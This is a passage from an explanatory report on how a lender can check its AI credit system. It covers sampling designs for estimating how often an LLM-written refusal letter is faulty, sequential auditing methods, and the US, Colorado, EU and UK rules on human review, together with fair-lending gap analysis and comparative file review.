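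A judge can beat the halving limit if marking an output is much easier than producing it. Comparing a letter with four recorded reasons may well be such a task. If so, the lender should be able to find a better judge. The lender can also get around the limit by sampling some letters at a higher rate than others.

### Reading more of the flagged letters

Kim gives a version of the formula for groups where the judge's reliability differs. In an example with two groups of 500 items, the design with the fewest human reviews has people read 33 items from the group with an R² of 0.8 and 61 from the group with an R² of 0.3. In the cases Kim tried, using separate sampling rates reduced the number of reviews by at most about 13% compared with a single rate.

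The lender can save far more by grouping letters by the judge's verdict. A standard rule, Neyman allocation, sets the number of letters read from each group in proportion to the group's size times the standard deviation of its marks. If a share p of the group's letters is faulty, that standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)).

| | Letters | Share faulty | Standard deviation | Letters to read | Faulty letters expected |
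|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,850 | 15.4% | 0.361 | 168 | 26 |
| Passed | 94,150 | 0.11% | 0.033 | 244 | 0.26 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1% | | 412 | 26 |

In theory, the lender gets its half-point margin from about 410 reviews instead of 1,522. The last column shows the weakness of this design. People reading the 244 passed letters would find no faulty ones about 77% of the time. The usual formula would then treat all the passed letters as certainly sound, and the lender would report a failure rate of around 0.9%, give or take 0.3 points. If people found one faulty letter among the 244, it would represent 386 others, and the estimate would jump to about 1.3%.

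An unnoticed change in the judge makes this worse. Suppose its sensitivity falls to 50%, so that it passes 500 faulty letters a month. There is still a 27% chance that the 244 passed letters people read include none of them. When that happens, the lender would typically report a rate of 0.5%, with a range from about 0.3% to 0.7%, when the true rate is 1%.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern in estimates that weight rare failures. When the labelled samples contained few of the failing programs, some estimates were far below a direct count, and others were far above it because a single rare failure dominated the result.

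The lender can reduce the danger by reading more passed letters than the allocation rule recommends. Reading 170 flagged letters and 1,000 passed ones gives a margin of 0.37 points in theory, which is smaller than the margin from the random sample of 1,522 and takes about 350 fewer reviews. Reviewers would still find no faulty passed letters about a third of the time, but the rule of dividing 3 by the number of clean reviews would then give an upper limit of about 280 missed faults a month.

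If people already read every flagged letter to correct the faulty ones, only the number of missed faults is uncertain. Suppose they find 900 faulty letters this way, and a random sample includes 1,433 passed letters, two of which are faulty. The estimate is then about 130 missed faults, with a 95% range from 36 to 478. The month's total is therefore between about 940 and 1,380, or 0.94% to 1.38%. The range extends further above the estimate than below it, which is appropriate when most of the uncertainty is about missed faults.

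The judge's error rates may also differ between kinds of letter. For example, it may misread the files of self-employed applicants more often. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's error rates in the estimate, within set limits, and an extension lets these rates vary between groups.

### Checking the estimate as reviews come in

So far the lender has waited until the end of the month to calculate its failure rate. Managers are more likely to watch a dashboard and act as soon as the rate looks bad. An ordinary 95% range doesn't account for this repeated checking, because each look is another opportunity for the range to miss the true rate. If managers look ten times at equal intervals while the data accumulate, the chance that at least one of the ranges misses the true rate is about 19%.

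Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, published a method in November 2026 whose ranges stay valid however often someone looks. It handles each output as it arrives:

1. One or more judges score the output.
2. Software sets the chance that a person will audit it. The chance is higher where earlier audits suggest that the human mark is hard to predict, but it never falls below a fixed minimum.
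3. A random draw decides whether the audit takes place.
4. The software gives each audited mark a weight of 1 divided by its chance of selection, uses the judges' scores to reduce the noise, and updates the range.

The updating step works like a series of bets. For each possible failure rate, the software tracks a hypothetical gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the rate is wrong. If the rate is right, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The software rules out each rate whose gambler has reached $20 and keeps the rest. Because the 5% limit covers the whole sequence of bets, managers can check the results every day and stop sampling whenever the range of remaining rates is narrow enough.

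The guarantee depends on choosing items for human review at random, not on the quality of the judges. When Gao and colleagues tested the method with biased judges, judges with strongly correlated errors, and judges that all failed on the same 8% of items, the ranges still contained the true value at least as often as guaranteed. In their main simulation, auditing the items on which judges disagreed worked markedly worse than auditing at random. Disagreement may still help staff find a faulty letter, but it is a poor guide to which items humans should mark to make the estimate more precise.

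On three real datasets, the method usually needed 10% to 25% fewer human labels than the best alternative. For example, it took about 870 labels, compared with 1,100, to measure to within roughly five points either way how often a model agreed with people's preferences between chatbot answers.

Two of its assumptions are a problem for the lender. It treats human marks as free of error, and it assumes that the underlying failure rate stays the same, although a change in that rate is one of the main things the lender wants to detect. Starting a new sequence each month would limit the second problem but widen the ranges early in the month.

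The rates in all the tests were also between about 50% and 62%, so audits quickly found many examples of both outcomes. In the experiments, the software began to direct the audits once it had at least 30 human marks. At the lender's failure rate, there is a 74% chance that the first 30 random letters contain no faulty ones. In that case, the software would have no examples of faults to help it learn where to look.

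## What do lending rules require of human and automated checks?

Lending rules can require a lender to monitor its system, involve a person in individual cases, or give applicants reasons for a decision. Meeting one of these duties does not satisfy the others. A good estimate of the failure rate shows the lender how well its system is working, but it does not determine which of these duties apply.

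None of the rules in the table sets a percentage of AI outputs that people must read. Fannie Mae's 10% sample, described earlier, covers closed loans and is a condition of selling loans to that company, not a law.

| Rule | Monitoring of the system | A person in individual cases | Reasons for the applicant | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2, guidance for US banks on managing models | Yes, as good practice | No | No | Current, but not enforceable |
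| Regulation B, a US rule on credit discrimination | No | No | Yes, the specific main reasons | In force |
| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | No | On request, where commercially reasonable | Yes, including the system's role | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Not specifically | On request, after a solely automated decision | Yes, the logic involved | In force |
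| EU Consumer Credit Directive | No | On request | Yes | National laws due to apply from November 20, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, for credit scoring | Yes | Trained people must oversee the system | Yes, on request | Main duties postponed to December 2, 2027 |
| UK data protection law, as amended in 2025 | Not specifically | On request, after a solely automated decision | Yes, information about the decision | In force |

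### Model risk management at US banks

In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on the statistical models that banks use to score borrowers and measure risk. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is known as SR 26-2. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued it jointly with the Federal Reserve. Three of its ideas bear on checking a system in use:

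- Ongoing monitoring examines whether a model still performs as expected when products, customers, data or markets change. The population stability index is one tool for this.
- Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what later happened, such as predicted defaults with actual ones.
- Effective challenge is critical analysis by objective experts. They need the knowledge to question a model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed.

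Effective challenge requires people to examine the model, but not each applicant's case. Without opening an applicant's file, an expert might ask why the lender's scoring system counts a short credit history so heavily. Outcomes analysis also has gaps, because refused applicants have no repayment record with the lender and refusal letters contain no predictions that can be checked against later events.

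SR 26-2 leaves each bank to decide how often to monitor a model and how much to cover. That decision depends on the kind of model, the data available and the model's "materiality", which combines its purpose with how much business depends on it. A system that makes 100,000 credit decisions a month would be highly material at most lenders. A bank that buys its model should still monitor it and analyse its outcomes, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

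SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into estimates, which leaves out simple fixed rules. It also excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks in several steps, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". At the lender, it would therefore cover the scoring system but not the language model that writes the letters, the LLM judge that checks them, or a short program that compares reason codes. Under the guidance, banks should use their own risk management to choose suitable controls for tools outside its scope.

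SR 26-2 is not enforceable, even for the scoring system. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, although regulators can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Because bank regulators issued it, it would not normally apply to a finance company outside a banking group.

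American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about AI themselves, especially about agentic AI. The regulators have acknowledged that more work remains. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the guidance, the OCC promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. The bulletin also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance for examiners on credit scoring models.

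A bank can apply the three ideas to its letters anyway. It could have someone outside the development team challenge the LLM judge and use the monthly random sample in place of outcomes analysis. It also has a legal reason to do so, because another rule governs the letters' contents.

### Regulation B and the reasons for a refusal

Regulation B carries out the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the main US law against discrimination in lending. It applies to banks and other lenders. After receiving a completed application, a lender generally has 30 days to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must send an adverse action notice that either gives the specific reasons or tells the applicant that they can ask for them within 60 days.

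The reasons a lender gives for denying credit must be the principal ones. The lender cannot merely say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The regulation's official commentary sets no limit on the number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help. If the lender used a scoring system, the reasons must come from factors the system scored. The lender must disclose them even when the applicant may not see their relevance, as in the commentary's example of the age of a car. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

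So a false reason in a refusal letter is a quality problem and may also breach federal law. The commentary also forbids a lender to leave out any principal reason. The lender's first review criterion, that every reason in the letter is among the main reasons for the decision, does not detect omissions. If high debts were the main reason for a refusal and a short credit history was a distant fourth, a letter that mentioned only the credit history would meet this criterion but omit the most important reason. The lender therefore needs a second criterion, that every principal reason appears in the letter. Its program for comparing codes could test both criteria by looking for codes that appear in only the letter or only the record.

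The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, applied these duties to AI in two circulars. In the first, from 2022, it said that a lender cannot use the complexity of its algorithm as an excuse for not giving specific reasons. In the second, from 2023, it warned lenders not to pick the closest item on the regulation's sample checklist when that item is not the real reason. For example, if a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of particular purchases, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

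The duty to give reasons comes from ECOA and Regulation B. The circulars are only the CFPB's interpretation of the law, so the duty would remain even if the agency withdrew them. The CFPB rewrote other parts of Regulation B in April 2026, but the law firm Orrick's summary, *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), does not list this duty among the three main changes.

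Under Regulation B, the lender must give accurate reasons whether a person or a language model writes the letter. The regulation does not require the lender to sample its letters or have anyone read them before they go out.

### The 2026 rule on disparate impact

One of the three changes removed the provisions that supported disparate-impact claims, which concern neutral-looking practices that disadvantage a protected group without sufficient justification. Suppose the lender's scoring system gives lower scores to people with short credit histories and so rejects recent immigrants more often. Under a disparate-impact rule, the lender might have to justify the practice even if nobody meant to disadvantage immigrants.

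The rule took effect on July 21, 2026. The other two changes narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricted the special credit programmes that for-profit lenders run for disadvantaged groups. Lenders still may not treat applicants differently because of race, sex, national origin or another protected characteristic, or use a stand-in for one of these to get around this ban.

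In a passage quoted in Bankers Compliance's *Disparate Impact Final Rule*, the CFPB concludes that the wording of ECOA does not authorise disparate-impact liability. It faults earlier interpretations for relying only on legislative history, the record of what lawmakers wrote and said about the bill. The US Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, partly because that law forbids making housing "otherwise" unavailable, a phrase about effects that has no equivalent in ECOA.

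The opposing case starts from the same legislative history, which Regulation B had long cited as evidence that Congress wanted lending law to include the "effects test" that courts used in employment cases. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* points out that the CFPB had never before taken the position that ECOA excludes disparate impact, and that the regulation is nearly 50 years old. The agency received about 64,500 comments on its proposal and said most opposed it, including some from consumer advocates, state attorneys general and members of Congress.

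In October 2026, opponents filed lawsuits challenging the rule. *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB. Under a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. ECOA generally gives applicants five years to sue, so a judge could later apply a different reading to a decision a lender makes now.

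The CFPB will no longer use statistical analysis of disparate impact to identify discriminatory lending under ECOA, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). This removes one reason for lenders to compare results between groups, but Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises them to keep analysing disparate impact because liability continues under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. A mortgage lender therefore has a stronger federal reason to continue than a lender that makes only unsecured personal loans.

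### Colorado's law on automated decisions

Colorado will give refused applicants a way to have a human review the decision. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. The legislature passed the bill, which rewrites a 2024 AI act, on May 12, 2026, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* (2026).

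It covers technology that "materially influences" an important decision about a person, including one about a financial or lending service. To meet this test, the system's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the result. The lender's scoring system clearly qualifies. Its letter-writing model probably does not, because the act excludes the routine communication of decisions. But the act does regulate what the lender has to tell applicants:

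1. Before it uses the system, the lender must give clear notice that it does so. A prominent link near the application form is enough.
2. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, it must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. It must also explain the applicant's rights and how to get more information, such as the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data used.
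3. If the applicant asks, it must explain how to obtain and correct that data and must offer "meaningful human review" of the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

An approval can count as an adverse decision if its terms are much worse than those similar customers get and are likely to restrict the applicant's access to credit. The right to correction covers facts but not opinions, predictions or scores. An applicant could have the lender remove a debt that belongs to someone else, but could not demand a higher score as a correction.

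Colorado's amended AI law requires banks to give customers refused using AI information about the types, categories and sources of data used, with instructions for requesting the data itself. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) overstates this requirement, saying that banks must show these customers all the data the AI used.

Colorado's act does not exempt lenders, but it lets them use an adverse action notice under federal law if the notice contains everything Colorado requires. An ordinary notice under Regulation B would fall short because it does not have to mention an automated system. The lender could add a short statement that such a system materially influenced the decision, with directions for getting more information and using the rights the act provides.

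#### What makes a human review meaningful in Colorado

The act requires a reviewer with the authority to approve, change or override the decision. That person must:

- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available
- have training in how to do the review
- not default to the system's output
- have enough information to understand what the output is for, its main limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the principal factors that produced it.

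At the lender, someone who looked only at the score and confirmed it would fail this test, but a trained loan officer who read the payslips and credit report and could reverse the refusal might pass. The hardest part to prove is that the officer does not automatically defer to the system. If officers uphold 98% of refusals, they may be deferring, or 98% of the refusals may be correct. Hidden cases with known errors, like those described earlier, would help distinguish between these explanations.

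Colorado's attorney general adopted detailed rules in November 2026. They cover loan servicing and debt collection as well as new loans, and set out when a company may decline a request for human review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), an article for recruiters, describes some of the other provisions. A company must confirm a request for human review within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and AI "may not assist" in it. The lender could therefore keep using its LLM judge to check letters, but not to help an officer reconsider a refusal. The ban on assistance guards against an officer following the machine a second time, but it also rules out help that might be useful, such as software that points the officer to contradictions in the file.

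The rules also presume that a score or ranking influenced a decision if the person deciding saw it beforehand or at the time. A company can rebut this with evidence that the person independently examined substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. Decisions that went against the system's output also count as evidence. The presumption matters little to a lender whose system decides alone, since the influence is obvious. But it gives a lender whose officers make the final decision an incentive to record disagreements with the system, or even to manufacture them. This is a risk because officers' changes can also make decisions worse.

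#### Objections and enforcement

Business groups objected to the timetable. AFSA (2026), a trade association for consumer lenders, warned that businesses might have only two months to prepare after the state settled its requirements. It argued that this was too little time to hire and train reviewers, give them access to primary evidence and build a case-tracking system.

The attorney general's office responded by promising to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce pointed out that this promise does not bind later enforcement decisions, and asked for at least 12 months after the final rules. The request for more time is reasonable, since setting up a human review team takes longer than adding a paragraph to a letter. But the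 statute already limits the duty to what is commercially reasonable.

Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and applicants gain no new right to sue under it. If a company can correct a violation, it normally gets 60 days to do so, but the attorney general can waive this period for knowing or repeated violations.

Enforcement is also on hold because the AI company xAI filed a suit against the earlier law in April 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). According to Staney, the pause lasts under a court order until two weeks after the judge rules. The starting date is still January 1, 2027, so lenders still have to prepare.

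The act requires lenders to keep compliance records for at least three years. It does not require them to monitor the system's accuracy or review a sample of decisions.

#### California's different threshold

California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day, but Zweifel-Keegan (2026) warns in *A view from DC* that the two states have "vastly different thresholds". California regulates technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A lender can stay outside the rules if a person knows how to interpret the technology's output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

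In Colorado, that person's involvement alone would not put the system outside the law, because the score could still materially influence the decision. California's privacy law also exempts personal data that federal financial privacy law covers, including much of what lenders hold about applicants.

### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR, which took effect in 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. An accompanying note in the regulation gives the example of an online credit application being refused automatically.

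An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must let the applicant obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for lenders to avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having a member of staff approve what a score suggested. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a woman whom a lender then refused. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

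The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender might not know how SCHUFA had produced the score. SCHUFA would know, but would have no duty to explain a decision it had not made. So adding a loan officer at the end of the process does not take a score outside Article 22 if a low score almost always leads to a refusal.

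The judgment does not specify how much influence the score may have. A lender can investigate where it stands by measuring how often its officers depart from the score and recording what other evidence they use when they do.

The GDPR also gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of these decisions. In February 2025, the same court interpreted this right in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A woman had been refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found her credit inadequate. The court required an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and said that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that telling the person how different data would have changed the result might be sufficient. A lender, for example, could tell an applicant that it would have approved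 the loan if monthly debt payments had been €200 lower.

Such a statement is a new claim for the lender to check. Software can test it by entering the changed figure into the scoring system and seeing whether the decision reverses, but a human reviewer could not verify it by reading the letter.

A newer law, the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, gives consumers the right to human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if software does not decide alone. Consumers can ask for a clear explanation, express a view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. Because this is a directive, lenders must follow the national laws that implement it, which member countries were told to apply from November 20, 2026.

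### The EU AI Act

The AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. It regulates both the "provider" that develops a system and the "deployer" that uses it. A lender that builds its own scoring system has both roles.

A provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. These people need to be able to understand its limits, interpret its outputs, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Under the act, the design should also help them remain aware of automation bias. After release, the provider must run a post-market monitoring system that collects and analyses performance data throughout the AI system's life.

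The deployer must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. It must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, suspend use if it finds a serious risk, and report serious incidents. Banks and other regulated financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in financial services law.

None of these provisions requires a person to approve every credit decision or review a fixed share of them. The act sets a minimum number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a camera to a database, where at least two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it.

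These duties do not yet apply to credit scoring. A 2026 amendment postponed their start from August of that year to December 2, 2027. The act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. For credit, this right applies only if the system is classified as high-risk.

The lender's letter-writing model would probably fall outside the high-risk category because it explains an assessment rather than making one. It is also outside SR 26-2 and probably outside the main definition in Colorado's act. The rules that matter most for its output are those on accurate reasons, which have been in force for years in the US and Europe.

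### The UK's relaxed rule

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed its version of Article 22 from February 2026. Previously, a UK lender could let software alone make a significant decision only under one of the three exceptions. It can now rely on almost any lawful basis for using personal data, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

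In return, the lender must give applicants information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The UK therefore now puts less emphasis on permission before a decision and more on correction after it.

The amended law defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". When judging whether involvement was meaningful, an organisation must consider how far it reached the decision through profiling, which includes using personal data to predict someone's financial reliability. Under the ICO's draft guidance, human involvement is meaningful only if a person assesses every decision.

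That is the closest any of these rules comes to setting a review percentage, which is 100%. A lender has to meet it only to avoid the label "solely automated". A UK lender may leave all its decisions to software if it provides the safeguards.

### When does a person's involvement count?

The legal tests differ in when the person must act and what they must do:

| Test | When the person acts | What makes the involvement count |
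|---|---|---|
| Colorado | After an adverse decision, on request | Authority, training, primary evidence, no defaulting to the system |
| California | Before the decision | Understanding of the output, analysis of other information, authority to change the decision |
| UK, in the ICO's draft guidance | Before every decision | Authority to change the decision and a real assessment of it |
| EU AI Act | While the system is in use | Competence, training, authority and support |
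| European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) | Not fixed | A real improvement in outcomes |

Having a person review every decision before it is made takes a lot of staff time. If the lender wanted to take all 100,000 of its monthly decisions outside the UK's definition, and each review took five minutes, it would need about 8,300 hours a month, or 56 people working 150 hours each. With only ten reviewers, each decision would get 54 seconds, and the lender would struggle to show that anyone had assessed the evidence.

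Reviewing appeals takes far less work. If the lender refuses 30,000 applicants a month and 2% of them ask for a review, two full-time staff could handle all 600 reviews at half an hour each. But the workload is small partly because few people appeal.

The first four tests mainly cover the reviewer's position and working methods, which a lender can document with job descriptions, training records and case notes. These records are useful because a reviewer needs time, evidence and authority to review a case properly. But the experiments described earlier suggest that people with all three can still follow bad advice or reject good advice.

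The EDPS's test, from a September 2025 paper, addresses this because it depends on whether oversight improves outcomes. It does not bind lenders, because the EDPS supervises the EU's own institutions. It is also harder to meet. If the lender's reviewers overturn 60 of those 600 refusals, they show that they are willing to disagree with the system, but they might have overturned the wrong 60.

To test whether the reviews correct real mistakes, the lender could give a second expert 30 of the overturned refusals and 100 of the upheld ones, in random order and without the score, the original decision or the first reviewer's decision. If the expert would approve most of the overturned refusals and few of the upheld ones, the reviews probably do correct mistakes. If the expert would approve similar shares of both groups, the review procedure may meet the law's literal requirements while doing little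 for applicants.

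## How should a lender divide the checking between people and machines?

The lender can divide the work according to where each kind of failure would show up. People can check individual files for problems such as a wrong income figure or an unfounded refusal. Automated checks can look for differences in approval rates between groups of applicants, since finding these requires comparing thousands of files.

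### Failures in one file and failures across thousands

The table sorts five possible failures. It assumes that the lender also runs a chatbot that answers applicants' questions.

| Failure | What one file shows | What all the records together show |
|---|---|---|
| The system records an income of $5,200 as $3,200 | A mismatch with the payslip | Little, unless the error is common |
| A letter blames a short credit history when the real reason was high debts | A mismatch with the scoring record | Nothing, unless software compares each letter with its record |
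| The chatbot promises an applicant approval | The false promise | Perhaps a rise in complaints |
| The lender approves one group less often | One decision that looks reasonable | The gap between the groups |
| The score no longer predicts who will repay | One unpaid loan | More unpaid loans than the score predicted |

The last row shows why reading more files does not always help. Suppose the score predicts that 5% of 10,000 loans will go unpaid, and 620 do. Reading one of those 620 files reveals little, because the lender expected about 500 unpaid loans. The total is more informative, since chance alone would rarely push it above about 545. The cause could be a weaker economy or a faulty score, and an expert has to work out which. Under the Federal Reserve guidance described earlier, banks set their own performance thresholds and consider adjusting or rebuilding a model when results keep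 falling outside them.

### A gap in approval rates

Suppose the month's 100,000 applicants belong to two groups. The lender approves 60% of the 87,500 people in the larger group and 55% of the 12,500 in the smaller one. If it approved 60% of the smaller group too, another 625 people would receive loans.

To judge whether chance could explain the gap, an analyst divides it by its standard error, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance:

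z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' approval rates, and n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants. If the lender treated the groups alike, z would fall below −1.96 or above 1.96 about 5% of the time. The table compares the full set of decisions with a random sample of 1,522 that contains both groups in the same proportions.

| | All decisions | Sample |
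|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 87,500 | 1,332 |
| Smaller group | 12,500 | 190 |
| 95% range for the gap | 4.1 to 5.9 points | −2.5 to 12.5 points |
| z | 10.5 | 1.3 |

The lender can measure the approval gap without having people read files, because it already stores every decision in a database and can count them all with almost no effort. A sample just large enough to measure the failure rate of letters to within half a point would show a statistically clear gap in only about one month in four. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap, people would have to read about 7,070 files, or 3,060 if they drew half from each group.

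Lenders often express such a gap as an adverse impact ratio, the disadvantaged group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. Here it is 55/60, or 0.92. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) criticises AI researchers for treating this rule as the whole legal test.

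The ratio can also mislead. If a lender approves 98% of one group and 92% of another, the second group is four times as likely to be refused, yet the ratio is a reassuring 0.94. If the smaller group has only 20 applicants, three decisions could lower the ratio from 1 to 0.75. The lender should therefore report the ratio along with the gap in percentage points, the gap's 95% range and the number of people affected.

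Lending has no official threshold. One practitioner interviewed for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) complained of "no concrete, crispy, guidance" from regulators, and another said that any reasonable method would do. The online lender Upstart calls for a standard threshold in *The State of Fair-Lending Testing*. A standard would make lenders easier to compare, but it could encourage them to stop looking for problems once they had passed.

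A clear gap in approval rates still does not show what caused it. Suppose the lender approves 80% of applicants with low debts and 30% of those with high debts, regardless of group. If 60% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller group have low debts, the lender will approve 60% of the larger group and 55% of the smaller. An analyst who compared applicants with similar debts would find no gap. Someone would then have to decide whether the lender needs to weigh debts so heavily, which is a question about the policy rather than any applicant's file.

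Many practitioners in *The Fair Lending Model* said they respond to a disparity by searching for a less discriminatory algorithm, a model that performs about as well with a smaller gap. The law firm Relman Colfax (2024) did this as the independent monitor of Upstart's lending model. It found lower approval rates for Black applicants and identified an alternative model that it believed would probably have been viable and reduced the gap. Yet it found no quantitative evidence that any of the model's variables was a close proxy for race or another protected characteristic. Checking a model's inputs one at a time may therefore miss a disparity that the whole model produces.

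Relman Colfax also found differences in interest rates for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, but did not pursue them because they were below the monitorship's thresholds for practical significance. A lender has to set such thresholds before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to choose ones it passes.

### When the lender doesn't know applicants' race

The calculation above assumes the lender knows each applicant's group. US mortgage lenders collect and report race and ethnicity, but Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking applicants for other loans about them, according to RATA Associates' *What a Fair Lending Exam Actually Asks For*. For those loans, analysts have to estimate race from other information. The OCC's *Fair Lending* (2023), a handbook for bank examiners, calls such information a proxy and lets examiners consider using it for non-mortgage loans.

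A common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), estimates a person's race from their surname and where they live. To simplify, suppose that everyone is either Black or white, and that 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black. The applicant lives in a district that is home to 2% of the region's Black residents and 0.5% of its white residents. The estimated chance that the applicant is Black is then (0.40 × 2) / (0.40 × 2 + 0.60 × 0.5), or about 73%.

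An analyst can use these probabilities as weights or assign each person to the likeliest group. Either way, the size of the measured gap depends on who gets the wrong label. Suppose the software correctly labels 70% of the smaller group and mistakenly adds 4% of the larger group to it:

| Who gets the wrong label | Larger group's measured approval rate | Smaller group's measured approval rate | Gap |
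|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60.0% | 55.0% | 5.0 points |
| People typical of their group | 59.8% | 56.4% | 3.4 points |
| Smaller-group members in richer districts and larger-group members in poorer ones | 60.5% | 51.4% | 9.1 points |

The last two rows contain the same number of wrong labels. In the third row, the lender approves 62% of the mislabelled people from the smaller group and 50% of those from the larger group. The software has partly measured the difference between rich and poor districts.

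*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) cites evidence that, in real data too, estimated race can make disparities look larger or smaller than they are. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) shows that methods of this kind can give accurate approval rates if the probabilities are right and the information behind them is related to approval only through race. An applicant's district may well break the second condition, because it also reflects wealth. In that case, the paper suggests using surnames alone if the lender has enough applicants.

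The lender could run both versions each month. If both show a gap, it should investigate. If they disagree, the estimate depends on the method. A gap estimated this way is a good reason to review individual files, but it is too uncertain to establish how many people the lender treated unfairly.

### Comparing similar applicants

Once statistics point to a gap, people can look for its cause through comparative file review, in which they compare similar applicants who received different results. The FDIC publishes the procedure that US bank examiners use. For loan approvals, it works like this:

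1. Take a sample of refused applicants from the group that may be at a disadvantage, and a sample of approved applicants from the comparison group.
2. Set aside everyone who was clearly qualified or clearly unqualified. Unequal treatment is likelier among the "marginal" applicants in between.
3. Record each remaining applicant's income, debts and other relevant facts, along with any help or exceptions that staff gave them.
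4. For each reason for refusal, find the refused applicant who came closest to qualifying. This person is the benchmark.
5. Look for approved applicants who were no better qualified than the benchmark, and ask the lender to explain the difference.

Step 3 is important because a lender's figures may not show that it helped some applicants more than others. In the FDIC's example, a lender counts one applicant's overtime pay, which lowers that person's debts to 42% of income, and approves the loan. It refuses another applicant at 46% without counting overtime that would have lowered the figure to 41%. The recorded figures make the first applicant look stronger, although the second would have looked stronger if the lender had counted overtime for both.

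When a bank has more than 150 refusals in the group of concern and more than 250 approvals in the comparison group, the OCC recommends that examiners read 75 to 150 of the refusals and 100 to 300 of the approvals. These samples are too small to measure a gap of five points, and examiners choose the marginal files by judgement, so they cannot extend the results to all applicants. But the review is meant to find individual cases of potential unequal treatment, and the OCC tells examiners to treat a clear one as an apparent violation even if the comparison involves only two files.

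For large volumes, the OCC prefers statistical models and uses file review to test them. Someone reading the files may find errors in the data or a legitimate bank policy missing from the model. In its handbook, the OCC warns examiners not to dismiss statistical results just because of what they find in the files. It also explains how to treat explanations that software would struggle to judge. For instance, examiners can accept that the choice between two applicants with different strengths was a close call, but should be sceptical of a "gut feeling" unless the loan officer can name a specific fact behind it.

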